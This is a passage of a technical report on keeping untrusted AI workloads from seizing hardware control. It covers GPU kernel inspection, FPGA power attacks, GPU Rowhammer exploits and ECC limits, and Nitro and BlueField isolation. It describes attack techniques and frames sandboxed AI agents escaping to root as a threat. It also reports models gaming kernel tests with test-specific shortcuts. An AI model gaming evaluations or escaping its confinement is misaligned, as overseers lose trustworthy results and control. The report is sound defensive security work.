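These results are good evidence that inspection can add little overhead for standard AI models, but the models tested were small. BERT had 110 million parameters and the model in the NanoGPT test had 124 million. The team also hadn't turned on memory encryption for the virtual machine that holds the GPU driver. Mai and colleagues exclude denial of service and leave Rowhammer, in which permitted memory accesses flip bits in nearby rows, to other defences.

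Later work extends parts of the approach to NVIDIA chips. *WarpGuard* (2026), which cites Honeycomb, deals with control-flow integrity in compiled NVIDIA code. Control-flow integrity is the requirement that a program jump only to permitted places. Much of the other recent work has focused on AI-generated kernels.

### What new weights can change

Replacing a model's weights doesn't change the instructions in its GPU kernels. If the model is dense, meaning it uses all its weights for every input, and its inputs have a fixed size, the memory addresses don't change either. For example, in a matrix with 1,000 weights per row, the weight in row 3, column 5 is at position 3 × 1,000 + 5 = 3,005, counting from 0, whether its value is 0.2 or −7. An operator who has validated the kernels once therefore doesn't need to validate them again when loading new weights of the same size.

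In many current models, the memory addresses the GPU reads are less predictable. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If each expert's weights occupy 1 million bytes, expert 5's weights start 5 million bytes into the array. The router's choice depends on both the input and the weights, so new weights can change which addresses the GPU reads.

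A checker can sometimes prove limits on an index computed at run time. If one kernel compares eight scores and immediately uses the position of the highest as an index, the checker may be able to prove that the index lies between 0 and 7. But if the kernel stores the index and another kernel reads it later, the second kernel needs a run-time check because its index comes from memory.

Table lookups raise the same problem. Language models convert each word or part of a word into a number and use that number to look up a row in a table. Recommendation models rely on such tables even more heavily. *KernelEvolve* (2025), by a team at Meta, reports that the tables in production recommendation models often exceed 100 GB and that lookups follow irregular patterns.

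Input sizes also vary. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a set of 235 GPU programming problems that NVIDIA drew from 124 AI models, typically varies the number of simultaneous inputs from 1 to 64 and their length from 128 to 8,192. Some problems use paged caches, which scatter a model's record of earlier text across memory and keep a list of where each piece is. Launch conditions like Honeycomb's can handle different sizes, but addresses read from the cache's list need run-time checks. The software may choose a different matrix kernel for each size, so the operator has to validate every kernel the software might choose.

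In all these cases, the weights and inputs only select among addresses that the existing code can produce. If each selection has a correct bounds check, malicious weights could make the model use the wrong expert, but could not make it access the driver's memory. The operator can still know all the code in advance.

### When a model writes the GPU kernels

That knowledge disappears if a model writes new kernels while the system is in use, or writes them faster than anyone can review them. Companies already use models for this work. Meta uses KernelEvolve, a system of AI agents, to write and optimise kernels for its recommendation models on NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own chips. The team reports that this cuts development time from weeks to hours. In April 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company also used a lot of AI to create its kernels.

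According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had adapted or written almost all the kernels needed to run a Claude model on AMD's MI355X. The work took about three days with "basically no human intervention". The figure covers only one model's prompt processing, in which the model reads its input before replying.

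*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tested six leading coding agents in July on problems taken from real AI services. None wrote kernels as fast as those already in use, and the best reached only 10.7% of the speed the hardware should allow. Slow performance may limit how widely companies adopt model-written kernels, but it doesn't make them secure, since a slow kernel can write to the wrong address as easily as a fast one.

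#### Why testing falls short

Developers usually test a generated kernel by comparing its output with that of a trusted program. A model that writes kernels to pass these tests may learn to exploit them. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) found that models frequently wrote shortcuts that depended on particular test values instead of solving the general problem. NVIDIA's researchers ran an AI agent on the problems in *SOL-ExecBench* and flagged 14.5% of its submissions as attempts to game the evaluation. The models were pursuing good scores, not hardware control, but a kernel that behaves differently under test conditions would also defeat a security test.

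Checks can also miss honest mistakes. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a model-written kernel that processes numbers in groups of four. If the input's length isn't a multiple of four, several threads write to the same memory location at once, an error called a data race. The kernel passed repeated tests, and NVIDIA's race checker didn't detect the error.

#### Proofs written by models

Several research groups now have AI models write proofs along with the code. The proofs are easier to trust than the models, because a separate program checks every step and rejects faulty proofs. Using a model also makes a conservative checker more practical, because when the checker rejects a safe kernel, the model can rewrite the kernel or try another proof without taking up a programmer's time.

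The important question for isolation is what each proof covers.

| System | What it aims to prove | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWright | Memory safety and absence of data races | 74% of model-written kernels for basic operations |
| ProofWright | Same results as a trusted program | 14% of the same set of problems |
| LARK | Same results as a trusted program, and absence of data races | 9 of 10 kernels from real AI services |

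ProofWright's most relevant result is that it verified 74% of kernels as memory-safe, meaning that they make no illegal memory accesses. Verification took about three minutes per kernel on average, which is reasonable for a kernel that will run for months but slow for an agent that writes one to use immediately. The remaining 26% weren't necessarily unsafe, but an operator would have to refuse them, have a model revise them, or confine them in another way.

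*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) shows why a correct kernel may still be dangerous. LARK uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove that a kernel produces the same output as a trusted program. It verified nine of ten kernels sampled from popular open-source AI software and found a previously unknown data race in the tenth.

LARK's mathematical model of the GPU has unlimited memory. The proof covers only the part of memory where the answer should appear, so a write elsewhere doesn't affect the theorem. Zhang and colleagues state that LARK does not guarantee that a kernel stays within the memory the host has allocated. A kernel could therefore compute the right answer and pass LARK's check while also writing outside its allocated memory. An operator concerned about hardware control would need a separate proof of memory safety or a barrier that confines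 the kernel.

Other tools combine the two goals. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) uses Lean to check a kernel's results and VerCors to check memory safety and data races. It also models rounding errors, which LARK ignores, and found faulty kernels that had passed both ordinary tests and proofs that assume exact arithmetic. *SentryWard* (2026) handles kernels in which groups of threads do different jobs at the same time. It checks that the groups coordinate correctly and that none uses a memory resource at the wrong time.

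These tools make inspection much more practical than it was in 2023. But the operator still has to make sure the GPU runs the same code the tool checked, and that the tool's model of the GPU matches the real chip. For kernels that an agent writes and runs within minutes, it is safer to rely mainly on confinement. Inspection can then reduce the number of dangerous kernels that confinement has to contain.

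### Circuits that disturb others through shared power

FPGAs add a problem that memory checks cannot address, because all the circuits on a chip share a power supply. A logic element draws a little current whenever it switches between 0 and 1. If enough elements switch at once, the supply voltage drops and signals across the chip slow down. A signal in a neighbouring circuit may then arrive too late for the clock tick that should capture it, so the circuit stores a wrong value. A deeper drop can shut down the chip.

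On a shared FPGA, a user's circuit can attack other users while staying in its region, following the bus rules and using only its own memory. Zeitouni, Dessouky and Sadeghi (2020), in their survey *SoK*, write that most such attacks are possible because the attacker's and victim's circuits share a supply voltage and users can load any circuit they like. Researchers have exploited these conditions to interrupt other users' work, introduce errors into it, and infer secret data from small changes in voltage. Ahmed and colleagues add that a malicious bitstream can cause short circuits.

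#### What checks can catch

Operators can look for dangerous circuits before loading them. Design-rule checks examine how a design connects its parts, while bitstream scanners search the finished file for suspicious structures, much as antivirus software does. An operator that builds the bitstream can use both. *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (Jin, Gohil and colleagues, 2020) describes provider-built bitstreams as the norm in commercial clouds.

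These checks work best against structures with a recognisable form, such as the ring oscillator, a loop of logic that keeps switching without any input. A rule can forbid the basic loop, but ring oscillators come in so many variants that Jin and colleagues devote a case study to them, and a rule that covers one may miss another. A scanner's detection rate therefore depends heavily on which circuits its developers tested, and a perfect score on known designs wouldn't show that it could recognise a new one.

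Circuits with a legitimate purpose are harder to judge. An encryption circuit might draw little power when its input is steady and much more when every bit keeps changing. Many copies running together could cause a disturbance that one copy would not. Power draw can't be determined from the design's structure alone, because it also depends on the data and on the activity of neighbouring circuits. A strict limit on switching activity would catch more dangerous circuits but also reject some of the fast, highly parallel designs that make FPGAs worth renting.

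#### Limiting the damage

An operator can limit a chip's power without having to recognise a harmful design. The operator measures how much power the chip uses and slows or stops it above a set level. This should protect the card from a sustained overload, but a brief voltage drop can cause an error before a slower power sensor responds. Stopping the whole chip would also interrupt any other tenants on it.

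Monitoring individual regions of the chip could help the operator identify the circuit causing a voltage disturbance and stop only that one. Voltage sensors spread across the chip can react faster than a meter for the whole card, but they respond only after a disturbance has begun, so a neighbouring circuit may have to repeat its work. Monitoring also does little to stop a circuit that only measures the voltage to spy on others, because such a circuit need not draw much power.

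Another option is to let customers use only designs that the operator has approved, which Zeitouni and colleagues call acceleration as a service. Microsoft's Azure offered FPGAs this way in 2020, as ready-made accelerators for machine learning. Unlike arbitrary circuits, approved designs are known in advance, so the operator can test each one under heavy loads and in combination with the others. However, customers cannot design new hardware.

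That restriction may become more of a burden as AI models get better at designing circuits. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* that its models had rewritten circuit descriptions for its own chip and for AMD's GPUs. It also tested them on a small processor core designed for FPGAs. The model used standard industry tools to confirm that its changes to AMD's circuits preserved their behaviour. Such tools can show that two circuits calculate the same results, but that doesn't guarantee that both are safe beside another tenant's circuit. An operator that approved designs one at a time would have to repeat its electrical tests for every new version.

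Renting each chip to one tenant, as commercial clouds generally do, is the simplest protection. It leaves no neighbouring tenant on the chip to attack, without requiring the operator to recognise every harmful circuit. However, it wastes capacity when a tenant needs only part of the chip.

Even with one tenant per chip, the operator's shell shares the chip and its power supply with the tenant's circuit. The attacks that Zeitouni and colleagues describe mainly target other tenants, so they don't show that a tenant's circuit can take control of the shell. But a voltage drop could presumably also cause errors in the logic that guards hardware control. The operator therefore still has reason to limit power and reject circuits that its checks flag as dangerous.

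## Memory faults that undo access rules, and what error correction can stop

Bits in GPU memory can flip, a physical weakness comparable to the power disturbances on shared FPGAs. NVIDIA GPUs keep their page tables in the same memory as the tenants' data, so a single flipped bit in a page table can change what a program may access.

In the earlier example, a program's page table maps page 5 to frame 9, which is 01001 in binary. If the first of those bits flips, the entry becomes 11001, or frame 25. A write to virtual address 20,580 then goes to physical address 25 × 4,096 + 100 = 102,500 instead of 36,964. If frame 25 holds another tenant's data, the program can change it. If frame 25 holds one of the program's own page tables, the program can give itself access to any memory on the GPU.

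A Rowhammer attack causes such flips deliberately. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges arranged in rows, and intensive access to some rows can drain charge from nearby ones until a bit changes. The attacking program needs to access only its own memory, so page tables don't block the attack, and a proof that a GPU kernel stays within its own memory doesn't rule it out.

### How error correction works

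The usual kind of ECC can repair one flipped bit in a group and detect two.

A small version protects four data bits with four extra ones, called check bits. The data bits go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the first three check bits go in positions 1, 2 and 4. Each of these check bits makes the number of 1s even in one set of positions:

- Set 1 contains positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Set 2 contains positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
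- Set 4 contains positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The last check bit, in position 8, makes the total number of 1s even, so the data 1011 becomes 01100110. Each of the first seven positions belongs to the sets whose numbers add up to it. For example, position 6 is in sets 2 and 4. This arrangement lets the circuit locate a single error.

| Positions that flip | Sets with an odd count | Total count | What the circuit does | Data it returns |
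|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Even | Nothing | 1011 |
| 6 | 2 and 4 | Odd | Flips position 6 back, since 2 + 4 = 6 | 1011 |
| 3 and 6 | 1 and 4 | Even | Reports an error it cannot repair | None |
| 2, 3 and 6 | 1, 2 and 4 | Odd | Flips position 7, since 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 | 0000 |

Two flips leave the total even but make some sets odd. A single flip can't produce that pattern, so the circuit detects the error. Three flips make the total odd, as a single flip would, so the circuit treats them as one error and changes a bit that was correct. The program receives 0000 instead of 1011, without any warning.

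The same method needs 8 check bits for 64 data bits. With r sets, there are 2^r possible patterns of odd and even counts. The circuit needs a different pattern for an error in each of the 64 + r positions, plus one for no error, so 2^r must be at least 64 + r + 1. Seven sets are the fewest that work, since they give 128 patterns and need 72, while six give only 64 and need 71. The check bit for the total is the eighth.

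### Attacks on cards without error correction

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer bit flips on a graphics card with its own memory. The card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 for workstations, uses GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory. They caused eight flips across four banks, which are separate sections of a memory chip. Flipping bits in AI models' weights reduced the models' accuracy by up to 80%.

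A few bit flips can do so much damage because some bits in a weight affect its value far more than others. In a 16-bit number format that many models use, flipping one particular bit turns 0.5 into 32,768.

GPUHammer corrupted data but gave the attacker no control over the hardware. Three attacks published in 2026 went further by altering page tables.

In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues found bit flips on 16 of 17 RTX A6000s but on none of eight cards from NVIDIA's newer Ada generation. The 16 cards had between 233 and 4,051 flips per GB of tested memory after six hours.

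The team then used a bit flip in a page table to read and write all of the GPU's and host's memory. The attacking program had only ordinary user privileges and took 63 seconds on average over 100 trials. ECC was off, as it is by default on this card. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), the attack also requires the IOMMU to be off, which is the default BIOS setting.

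In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues altered a higher level of the page table and also gained root access to the host when the IOMMU was off. They found more than 1,100 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a widely used desktop card, so the weakness extends beyond expensive workstation models.

GPUBreach, the RTX A6000 attack described earlier, used unchecked driver data to take over the host despite an active IOMMU. Lin and colleagues, from the Toronto group behind GPUHammer, first gained control of the GPU's memory by flipping a bit in a page table while ECC was off.

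The same paper shows what an attacker could do without leaving the GPU. In one test, the attacker took turns on the GPU with a victim's program and stole secret keys from an NVIDIA encryption library. In another, the attacker changed a single instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which reduced models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. The weights stayed intact, so checking them would not have revealed the attack. An attack like this also undermines inspection before launch, because it changes the code after the checker has examined it.

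### GPUThor

ECC was enough to stop all of these attacks. In *GPUThor*, the Toronto group's next paper, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) used a more intensive form of Rowhammer to cause several flips close together. They first tested four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards with ECC off, covering four memory banks on each. The last two columns count places where two or three bits flipped within the same 16 bytes.

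| Card | Flips per GB | Double flips | Triple flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

The paper reports 16 to 758 flips per GB for the four earlier attacks on the RTX A6000. These comparisons are rough because cards of the same model vary widely, but GPUThor's figure for the A6000 is still 28 times that of the most vulnerable card in the GDDRHammer study.

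#### With ECC on

In the GPUThor tests, Lin and colleagues enabled ECC only on the A6000, because they had rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not let customers turn it on.

Across four banks of the A6000, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, about one per hour. They also caused one silent error, which the GPU recorded as a successful repair. Three bits had flipped and ECC changed a fourth, much as in the small code above.

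On these cards, a single detected error stops every program on the GPU and makes it unusable until someone resets it. Using a published average repair time of 18 minutes, Lin and colleagues estimate that a persistent attacker could keep the machine offline for about 5.5 hours a day. The GPU also replaces each faulty row with a spare, but each bank has only eight spares. After the ninth error in one bank, which came in less than 18 hours, the A6000 reported itself as eligible for return as defective.

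The team also gained root access to the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on. The error was silent, so the attacking program kept running and could then use the GPUBreach method.

When ECC detected an error, the attack exploited the roughly 10 milliseconds that NVIDIA's driver takes to stop the GPU, during which GPU kernels can keep using the corrupted data. If the IOMMU was off, the attack's final steps took less than 1 millisecond. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable for the attack. Stopping the GPU immediately would presumably block this route, but not the one that uses silent errors.

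The attacker, who had sole use of the card throughout, took about four days to find suitable errors and then under two minutes to carry out the attack. The result with both protections on depends on one silent error on one card, so it proves that the combination can fail but is weak evidence of how often it would fail elsewhere.

NVIDIA does not publish its ECC design, but Lin and colleagues infer that it stores eight check bits for every 128 bits of data. By the formula above, 128 data bits need nine check bits to repair every single flip and detect every double flip. If the inference is right, NVIDIA's code must fall slightly short of that guarantee.

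### Which memory the results cover

In all five papers, the flips occurred in GDDR6 memory on NVIDIA cards. But GDDR6 alone doesn't make a card vulnerable to these techniques. GPUThor found no flips on an A10, an Ampere data-centre card with GDDR6, and none on an Ampere laptop GPU or several Ada cards. It suggests that these cards may have different built-in defences against Rowhammer, or may not be vulnerable.

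Large AI servers mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips close to the processor. GPUThor tested one such GPU, an A30 with HBM2, and found no bit flips in the 1 GB examined. GPUBreach notes that nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on GPUs with HBM2 or HBM3.

However, laboratory experiments by Olgun and colleagues (2023), which Hu and colleagues cite, found that HBM2 chips are vulnerable to Rowhammer. It remains unclear whether a program running on a GPU can access the memory in a way that triggers the fault.

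Newer memory adds another layer of protection, ECC on the memory chips themselves. HBM3 chips have 32 check bits for every 272 bits of data and can report whether they repaired an error. The related HBM3E and the newest graphics memory, GDDR7, also have on-chip ECC. Lin and colleagues warn that on-chip ECC reduces the number of visible errors but can still fail when several bits flip. They point to a successful attack on DDR5, a type of host memory with similar protection.

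If one technique finds few or no bit flips, that is only weak evidence that the memory is safe. GPUHammer found two flips per bank on the RTX A6000 in 2025, and some researchers concluded that graphics memory was highly resistant. A year later, GPUThor found more than 14,000 per bank on the same model. The tests on the A30 and the Ada cards rule out an easy attack with current methods, but they do not prove that the hardware is secure.

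Even less is known about AMD's GPUs, since none of these papers tested one. AMD's security bulletin *GPUHammer* (2025) lists the company's products with GDDR6 memory and recommends ECC. It states that ECC will detect corruption and either fix or report it. The textbook error-correcting code guarantees this only for one or two bit flips.

### What error correction costs

ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory on a GDDR6 card, or 3 GB of the RTX A6000's 48 GB. Hu and colleagues cite slowdowns of 3% to 10%. The lost memory and speed help explain why ECC is often off. GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

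ECC is still well worth enabling for an operator who runs untrusted workloads. With ECC off, GPUThor's improved technique reduced the total time for a page-table attack on the A6000 from almost 22 hours to 1.1 minutes. With ECC on, preparation alone took four days, and mistakes could crash the GPU and alert the operator.

Data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards can also confine a detected error to the program that triggered it. This reduces the risk that one tenant crashes other tenants' work, but it doesn't help with silent errors.

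Stronger codes could handle more flips. Chipkill, a type of ECC developed for servers, can keep data intact when a whole memory chip fails, but it would probably need more check bits and slow the GPU further. Another option is an integrity check, a longer code that detects corrupted data without repairing it. Checking only the page tables should add less overhead than protecting all of memory, because the tables are small. However, a flip elsewhere could still corrupt other tenants' data.

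### Stopping flips or limiting the damage

GDDR6 chips already have a defence that monitors for heavily used rows and refreshes the charge in their neighbours, but all five attacks evaded it. A stronger version would count accesses to every row and force a refresh before nearby bits could flip. The margin for error is small, because Hu and colleagues found that typical vulnerable bits in GDDR6 flipped after about 11,000 activations of nearby rows, compared with a reported threshold of about 139,000 for DDR3, an older type of host memory. Access counting would address the cause of the problem, but it needs support in the memory hardware, and researchers have not yet measured its overhead on GPUs.

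Software can make page tables harder to corrupt. NVIDIA's driver first places them in an area far from user data, but when that area fills up, it puts new page tables in the same pool as user data. Hu and colleagues recommend always keeping page tables physically apart from user data. To do this, the driver would need an accurate map of how rows are arranged on the chip, because rows with neighbouring numbers are not always physical neighbours. In their tests, the rows that caused flips were numbered up to 15 places away from the affected row. Separation would protect the access rules but leave other data exposed, including model weights and the GPU's program code.

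If the driver had properly checked everything the GPU writes, it would have stopped GPUBreach's last step, even after the attacker had taken over the GPU's memory. Such checks are probably the most useful software defence for the host, since they work regardless of how the data became corrupted. But they don't protect other tenants' data on the GPU.

Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025. The company replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice.

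### NVIDIA's guidance

The Hacker News (2025) reported in July that NVIDIA had urged customers to turn on system-level ECC after GPUHammer. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* adds that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs with ECC on the memory chips use it automatically.

NVIDIA published new guidance in August 2026, when the GPUThor results became public. OSG (2026), a computing network for researchers, summarised it for its members. NVIDIA recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, choosing data-centre products where security matters most, and monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets. OSG warns that ECC is not a complete defence and that a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem.

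The attacks on the RTX A6000 support combining the two protections:

| ECC | IOMMU | Attack that gained control of the host | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | GDDRHammer | A flip in a page table |
| Off | On | GPUBreach | A flip in a page table and unchecked data in the driver |
| On | Off | GPUThor | Errors that ECC detected but could not repair |
| On | On | GPUThor | One silent error and unchecked data in the driver |

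According to OSG's summary, NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the attack on the host. "Substantially limit" fits the evidence better, because the IOMMU stopped the attacks that wrote directly to protected host memory but not those that used the driver.

Monitoring may reveal an attack during the days of preparation, because a sudden rise in repaired errors is a warning sign. But GPUThor reports that the counter for repaired errors became unreliable after a few thousand errors. The GPU's record of replaced rows also misses silent errors.

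TNW's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the researchers also advise against sharing a GPU between tenants who don't trust each other. Avoiding sharing protects tenants from one another, but the host remains at risk from any untrusted program on the card. TNW's examples include a sandboxed AI agent. As with the driver flaws, an agent that can launch its own GPU programs is a much greater risk than a chatbot that can't.

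## Keeping firmware, management and network control away from the host

GPUThor gained root access to a host after about four days of memory attacks, but a tenant who rents a bare-metal server has root access from the start. The operator therefore can't trust anything that runs on the main processors, and has to keep hardware control in parts that the host cannot command.

| Power to keep outside the host | What a tenant could do with it |
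|---|---|
| Writing firmware | Leave altered firmware behind for the next tenant |
| Power and resets | Keep the server running after the operator orders it to stop |
| Network settings | Reach other tenants' servers or the operator's management systems |
| Settings of the links between accelerators | Connect to GPUs in another tenant's servers |
| Wiping and checking | Make a contaminated server look clean |

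Amazon's Nitro System and NVIDIA's BlueField both put a separate computer inside the server to take over some of this control from the host. Nitro protects the server's firmware, reset controls and network connection. BlueField mainly protects the network and itself, so an operator who uses it needs other protection for the rest of the server.

### How a Nitro server starts

Amazon's EC2 rental service has used the Nitro platform for every server type launched since the beginning of 2018, according to AWS (2024). The tenant's software runs on the main board's processors, while one or more Nitro cards handle networking, storage and management. These cards are small computers built around chips that AWS designed. They connect to the main board by PCIe and share its enclosure and power supply, but they have their own processors and firmware.

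One card, the Nitro Controller, is in charge of the others and of the main board. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes how it starts a server:

1. The controller runs code from its boot ROM, a memory whose contents are fixed at manufacture. This code checks the next stage of firmware before running it.
2. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores keys and records what software has started, guards the keys to the rest of the controller's data. If any firmware has changed, the data stays encrypted and the server goes out of service.
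3. The Nitro Security Chip, which sits on the main board, holds the main processors and the BMC in reset through their physical reset pins. Meanwhile, the controller verifies the BIOS (the firmware that starts the main processors), the BMC's firmware and all other system firmware.
4. The controller tells the security chip to release the reset pins. The processors and the BMC now start, using the firmware that the controller has just verified.
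5. If the server will run virtual machines, the controller supplies AWS's hypervisor on a read-only virtual drive, and the main board starts from it. A bare-metal server skips this step.

The order matters because altered firmware that was already running could interfere with the check. While the processors are in reset, nothing a previous tenant left on the main board can run.

In secure boot, each stage of software checks the signature of the next. NVIDIA recommends it for every processor in a data centre that runs an operating system, including those in BMCs and DPUs. But secure boot would accept malicious firmware signed with a stolen key. NVIDIA therefore also recommends measured boot, which records a fingerprint of each stage in a TPM so the operator can later see what ran. Neither method shows that approved code is free of mistakes. AWS has used formal methods, a kind of mathematical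 proof, to check the controller's start-up code.

### The chip between the processors and the firmware

The Nitro Security Chip stays active after the server starts, intercepting every operation on the main board's permanent storage devices, including those that hold firmware, and on the slow internal links used for system management. If a bare-metal tenant with root access tries to overwrite the BIOS, the attempt has to pass through this chip. The chip is controlled by the Nitro Controller, so root access doesn't help the tenant get past it.

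On a server with virtual machines, the hypervisor should already stop an attempt to update firmware, and the chip is a second barrier. A bare-metal server has no hypervisor, so AWS relies on the chip to keep the main processors from updating firmware.

The chip also sits on the PCIe connection between the main processors and the BMC, so AWS can block traffic between them. AWS doesn't need that path to manage the server because the Nitro cards have their own private connection to the BMC. On NVIDIA's DGX B300, by contrast, software on the host can reach the BMC if it has a password.

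AWS can update the Nitro cards' firmware while tenants' workloads run. It uses signed packages and doesn't involve the main board.

### Parts that answer but never call

In *passive communication*, management components wait for commands, carry them out and return results, but never start an exchange. AWS's *Passive communications design* describes a hypervisor that waits for commands from the Nitro Controller over a private PCIe channel. The controller in turn waits for commands from EC2's control plane, the central services that start, stop and configure customers' servers.

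For example, stopping a virtual machine works like this:

1. A control-plane service sends the command over an encrypted connection.
2. The controller verifies the sender's identity, checks that this sender may give this kind of command, and logs the request.
3. The controller passes the command to the hypervisor.
4. The hypervisor stops the virtual machine and returns the result.

On bare metal, the controller replaces the last two steps with actions through its private BMC connection and the security chip. These actions don't depend on the tenant's operating system.

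Even routine reporting follows the rule. The controller doesn't send out performance figures or logs, but waits for the control plane to collect them.

AWS doesn't have to distinguish suspicious outgoing connections from normal ones, because the hypervisor and the controller never open any in normal operation. Any attempt must come from a fault or an intrusion, and AWS says its systems block it and alert staff. The hypervisor has no networking software.

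An intruder who controlled one of these parts could still put false or malformed data into a reply to a legitimate request. AWS therefore has both sides check the contents of each message, and it reports having proved that the controller's code for reading commands has no memory-safety errors. AWS says the system is "highly likely" to detect and block an escape from the main board to the cards, but publishes no test results to support that estimate.

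### What accelerators change

A GPU adds a second set of processors and firmware on the tenant's side of a Nitro server. The Nitro Hypervisor assigns GPUs and other accelerators to virtual machines and recovers from hardware errors. AWS says its separate management path cannot do these jobs, so part of accelerator management stays on the main processors.

According to AWS, virtual machines connect directly to GPUs and other accelerators by pass-through, so the tenant's own driver can send control commands to the GPU. Nitro protects the server around the GPU, but the GPU has to enforce limits on its own clocks, power and memory.

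It is unclear how far Nitro protects an accelerator's firmware. AWS says the controller manages the firmware loaded onto the server's other components. But when it describes how the controller and the security chip control firmware updates, it names only the main board and the Nitro cards. If a GPU keeps firmware in flash memory on its own card, the GPU's signature check may be the main protection against tampering by a bare-metal tenant.

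AWS (2026) states in its slides that the design enforces confidentiality on AI accelerators as well as ordinary servers, meaning that AWS staff cannot read customers' data. The slides contain no comparable claim that customers cannot change an accelerator's firmware.

### What the outside review examined

In late 2022, AWS hired the security company NCC Group to review Nitro's design (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, a blog post by AWS vice president Liguori, lists the seven claims that NCC Group examined. Six concern what AWS's employees can access and how AWS controls its administrative commands. The seventh is that Nitro servers run only tested and signed software from an authorised service.

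NCC Group found that the design supports all seven. This is useful evidence about the operator's side of the system, where a stolen administrator account could otherwise give an attacker easy control of the hardware. For instance, administrators' permissions expire after a short time, and quotas limit how many servers a misused permission can affect.

However, the claims include no assurance that a tenant cannot escape from the main board or rewrite its firmware. According to *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of the report (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the reviewers interviewed AWS's engineers and read design documents but did no hands-on testing. They did not review the hypervisor, the Nitro cards or the software on them, and they don't guarantee that AWS built the system as designed.

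The evidence that the security chip stops a hostile bare-metal tenant therefore comes mostly from AWS's own description. The design is sound in principle, because the tenant's commands have to pass through a physical barrier. But a mistake in the chip or the controller could defeat that barrier, and NCC Group did not look for such mistakes.

### BlueField's zero-trust mode

AWS uses Nitro only for its own service, while NVIDIA sells its BlueField DPUs to other operators. A BlueField card has Arm processors that run their own operating system. How well the card resists the host depends on its mode, as NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* explains:

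| Mode | What controls the network card | What the host can do |
|---|---|---|
| DPU mode (the default) | The card's Arm processors | Use the network, and manage some of the card's settings |
| Zero-trust mode | The card's Arm processors | Use the network |
| NIC mode | The host | Use and manage the card like an ordinary network card |

In the default mode, all the host's traffic passes through a virtual switch that the Arm processors control. The card blocks the host's network connection until this switch has loaded, and the host's driver can't start until the card has configured itself. This keeps a tenant off the network until the operator's rules are in force.

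The default mode of a BlueField-3 depends on a trustworthy host administrator. NVIDIA's instructions describe how an administrator can switch the card to NIC mode from the host, with the change taking effect after a power cycle. The card's Arm operating system then doesn't start, so the tenant's traffic reaches the network without passing through the operator's software on the card. On a bare-metal server the tenant is the administrator, so the default mode isn't enough to keep network control away from the tenant.

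Zero-trust mode closes the host's management path to the card. The host loses five abilities, which NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost*, the manual for the tool that sets the restrictions, also lists:

| What the host loses | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Port ownership | Making itself the owner of the card's network port |
| Firmware flashing | Replacing the card's firmware |
| Tracing | Using a diagnostic tool that records activity inside the card |
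| Hardware counters | Reading traffic counts for the physical port |
| RShim | Reaching the registers of the card's Arm processors |

Firmware flashing and RShim matter most for hardware control, because either could let the host change the component meant to restrict it. Tracing and counters mainly reveal information.

The operator uses the card's Arm processors to set and lift the full restrictions. The tool has separate options for port ownership, tracing, counters and RShim, so an operator who turns on the mode without selecting them may leave some of them unrestricted. The tool's manual says that some restrictions need a firmware reset and the RShim restriction needs a power cycle, while *Modes of Operation* calls for a power cycle whenever an operator uses any of the four options. It is safest to power-cycle the server and check the settings before a tenant uses it.

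#### How the operator keeps control

When the host is shut out, the operator manages the card through its Arm processors or a BMC on the card. NVIDIA's deployment guide *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (July 2026) describes a setup that puts all management traffic on a separate network. The card appears to the host as a standard network card, and the host has no access to the management software behind it. To change a routing rule, the operator sends the change over the management network to the card, which applies it to the tenant's traffic regardless of which operating system the tenant runs, or whether it runs one at all.

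This makes the management network an important target. The guide requires operators to replace the default password on each card's BMC and to use the same new password on every card the system manages. Anyone who stole that password and reached the management network could presumably take control of all the cards.

The guide also explains how to install Argus, a program on the card that inspects parts of the host's memory. Argus can report new processes and suspicious network connections without any software on the host. That could help an operator notice an AI agent that has gained root access, because the agent can't simply switch off the monitor. But it also lets the operator see into the tenant's memory, which a tenant with confidential data may not accept.

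#### What BlueField leaves uncovered

None of the five restrictions protects the host's BIOS, the GPUs' firmware or the server's power controls, so an operator has to combine BlueField with settings outside it. NVIDIA Infra Controller (NICo), software for managing rented bare-metal servers, adds some of these. According to NVIDIA's *Key Capabilities*, NICo locks the BIOS against unauthorised changes while a tenant has the server, and it manages the BMC's passwords.

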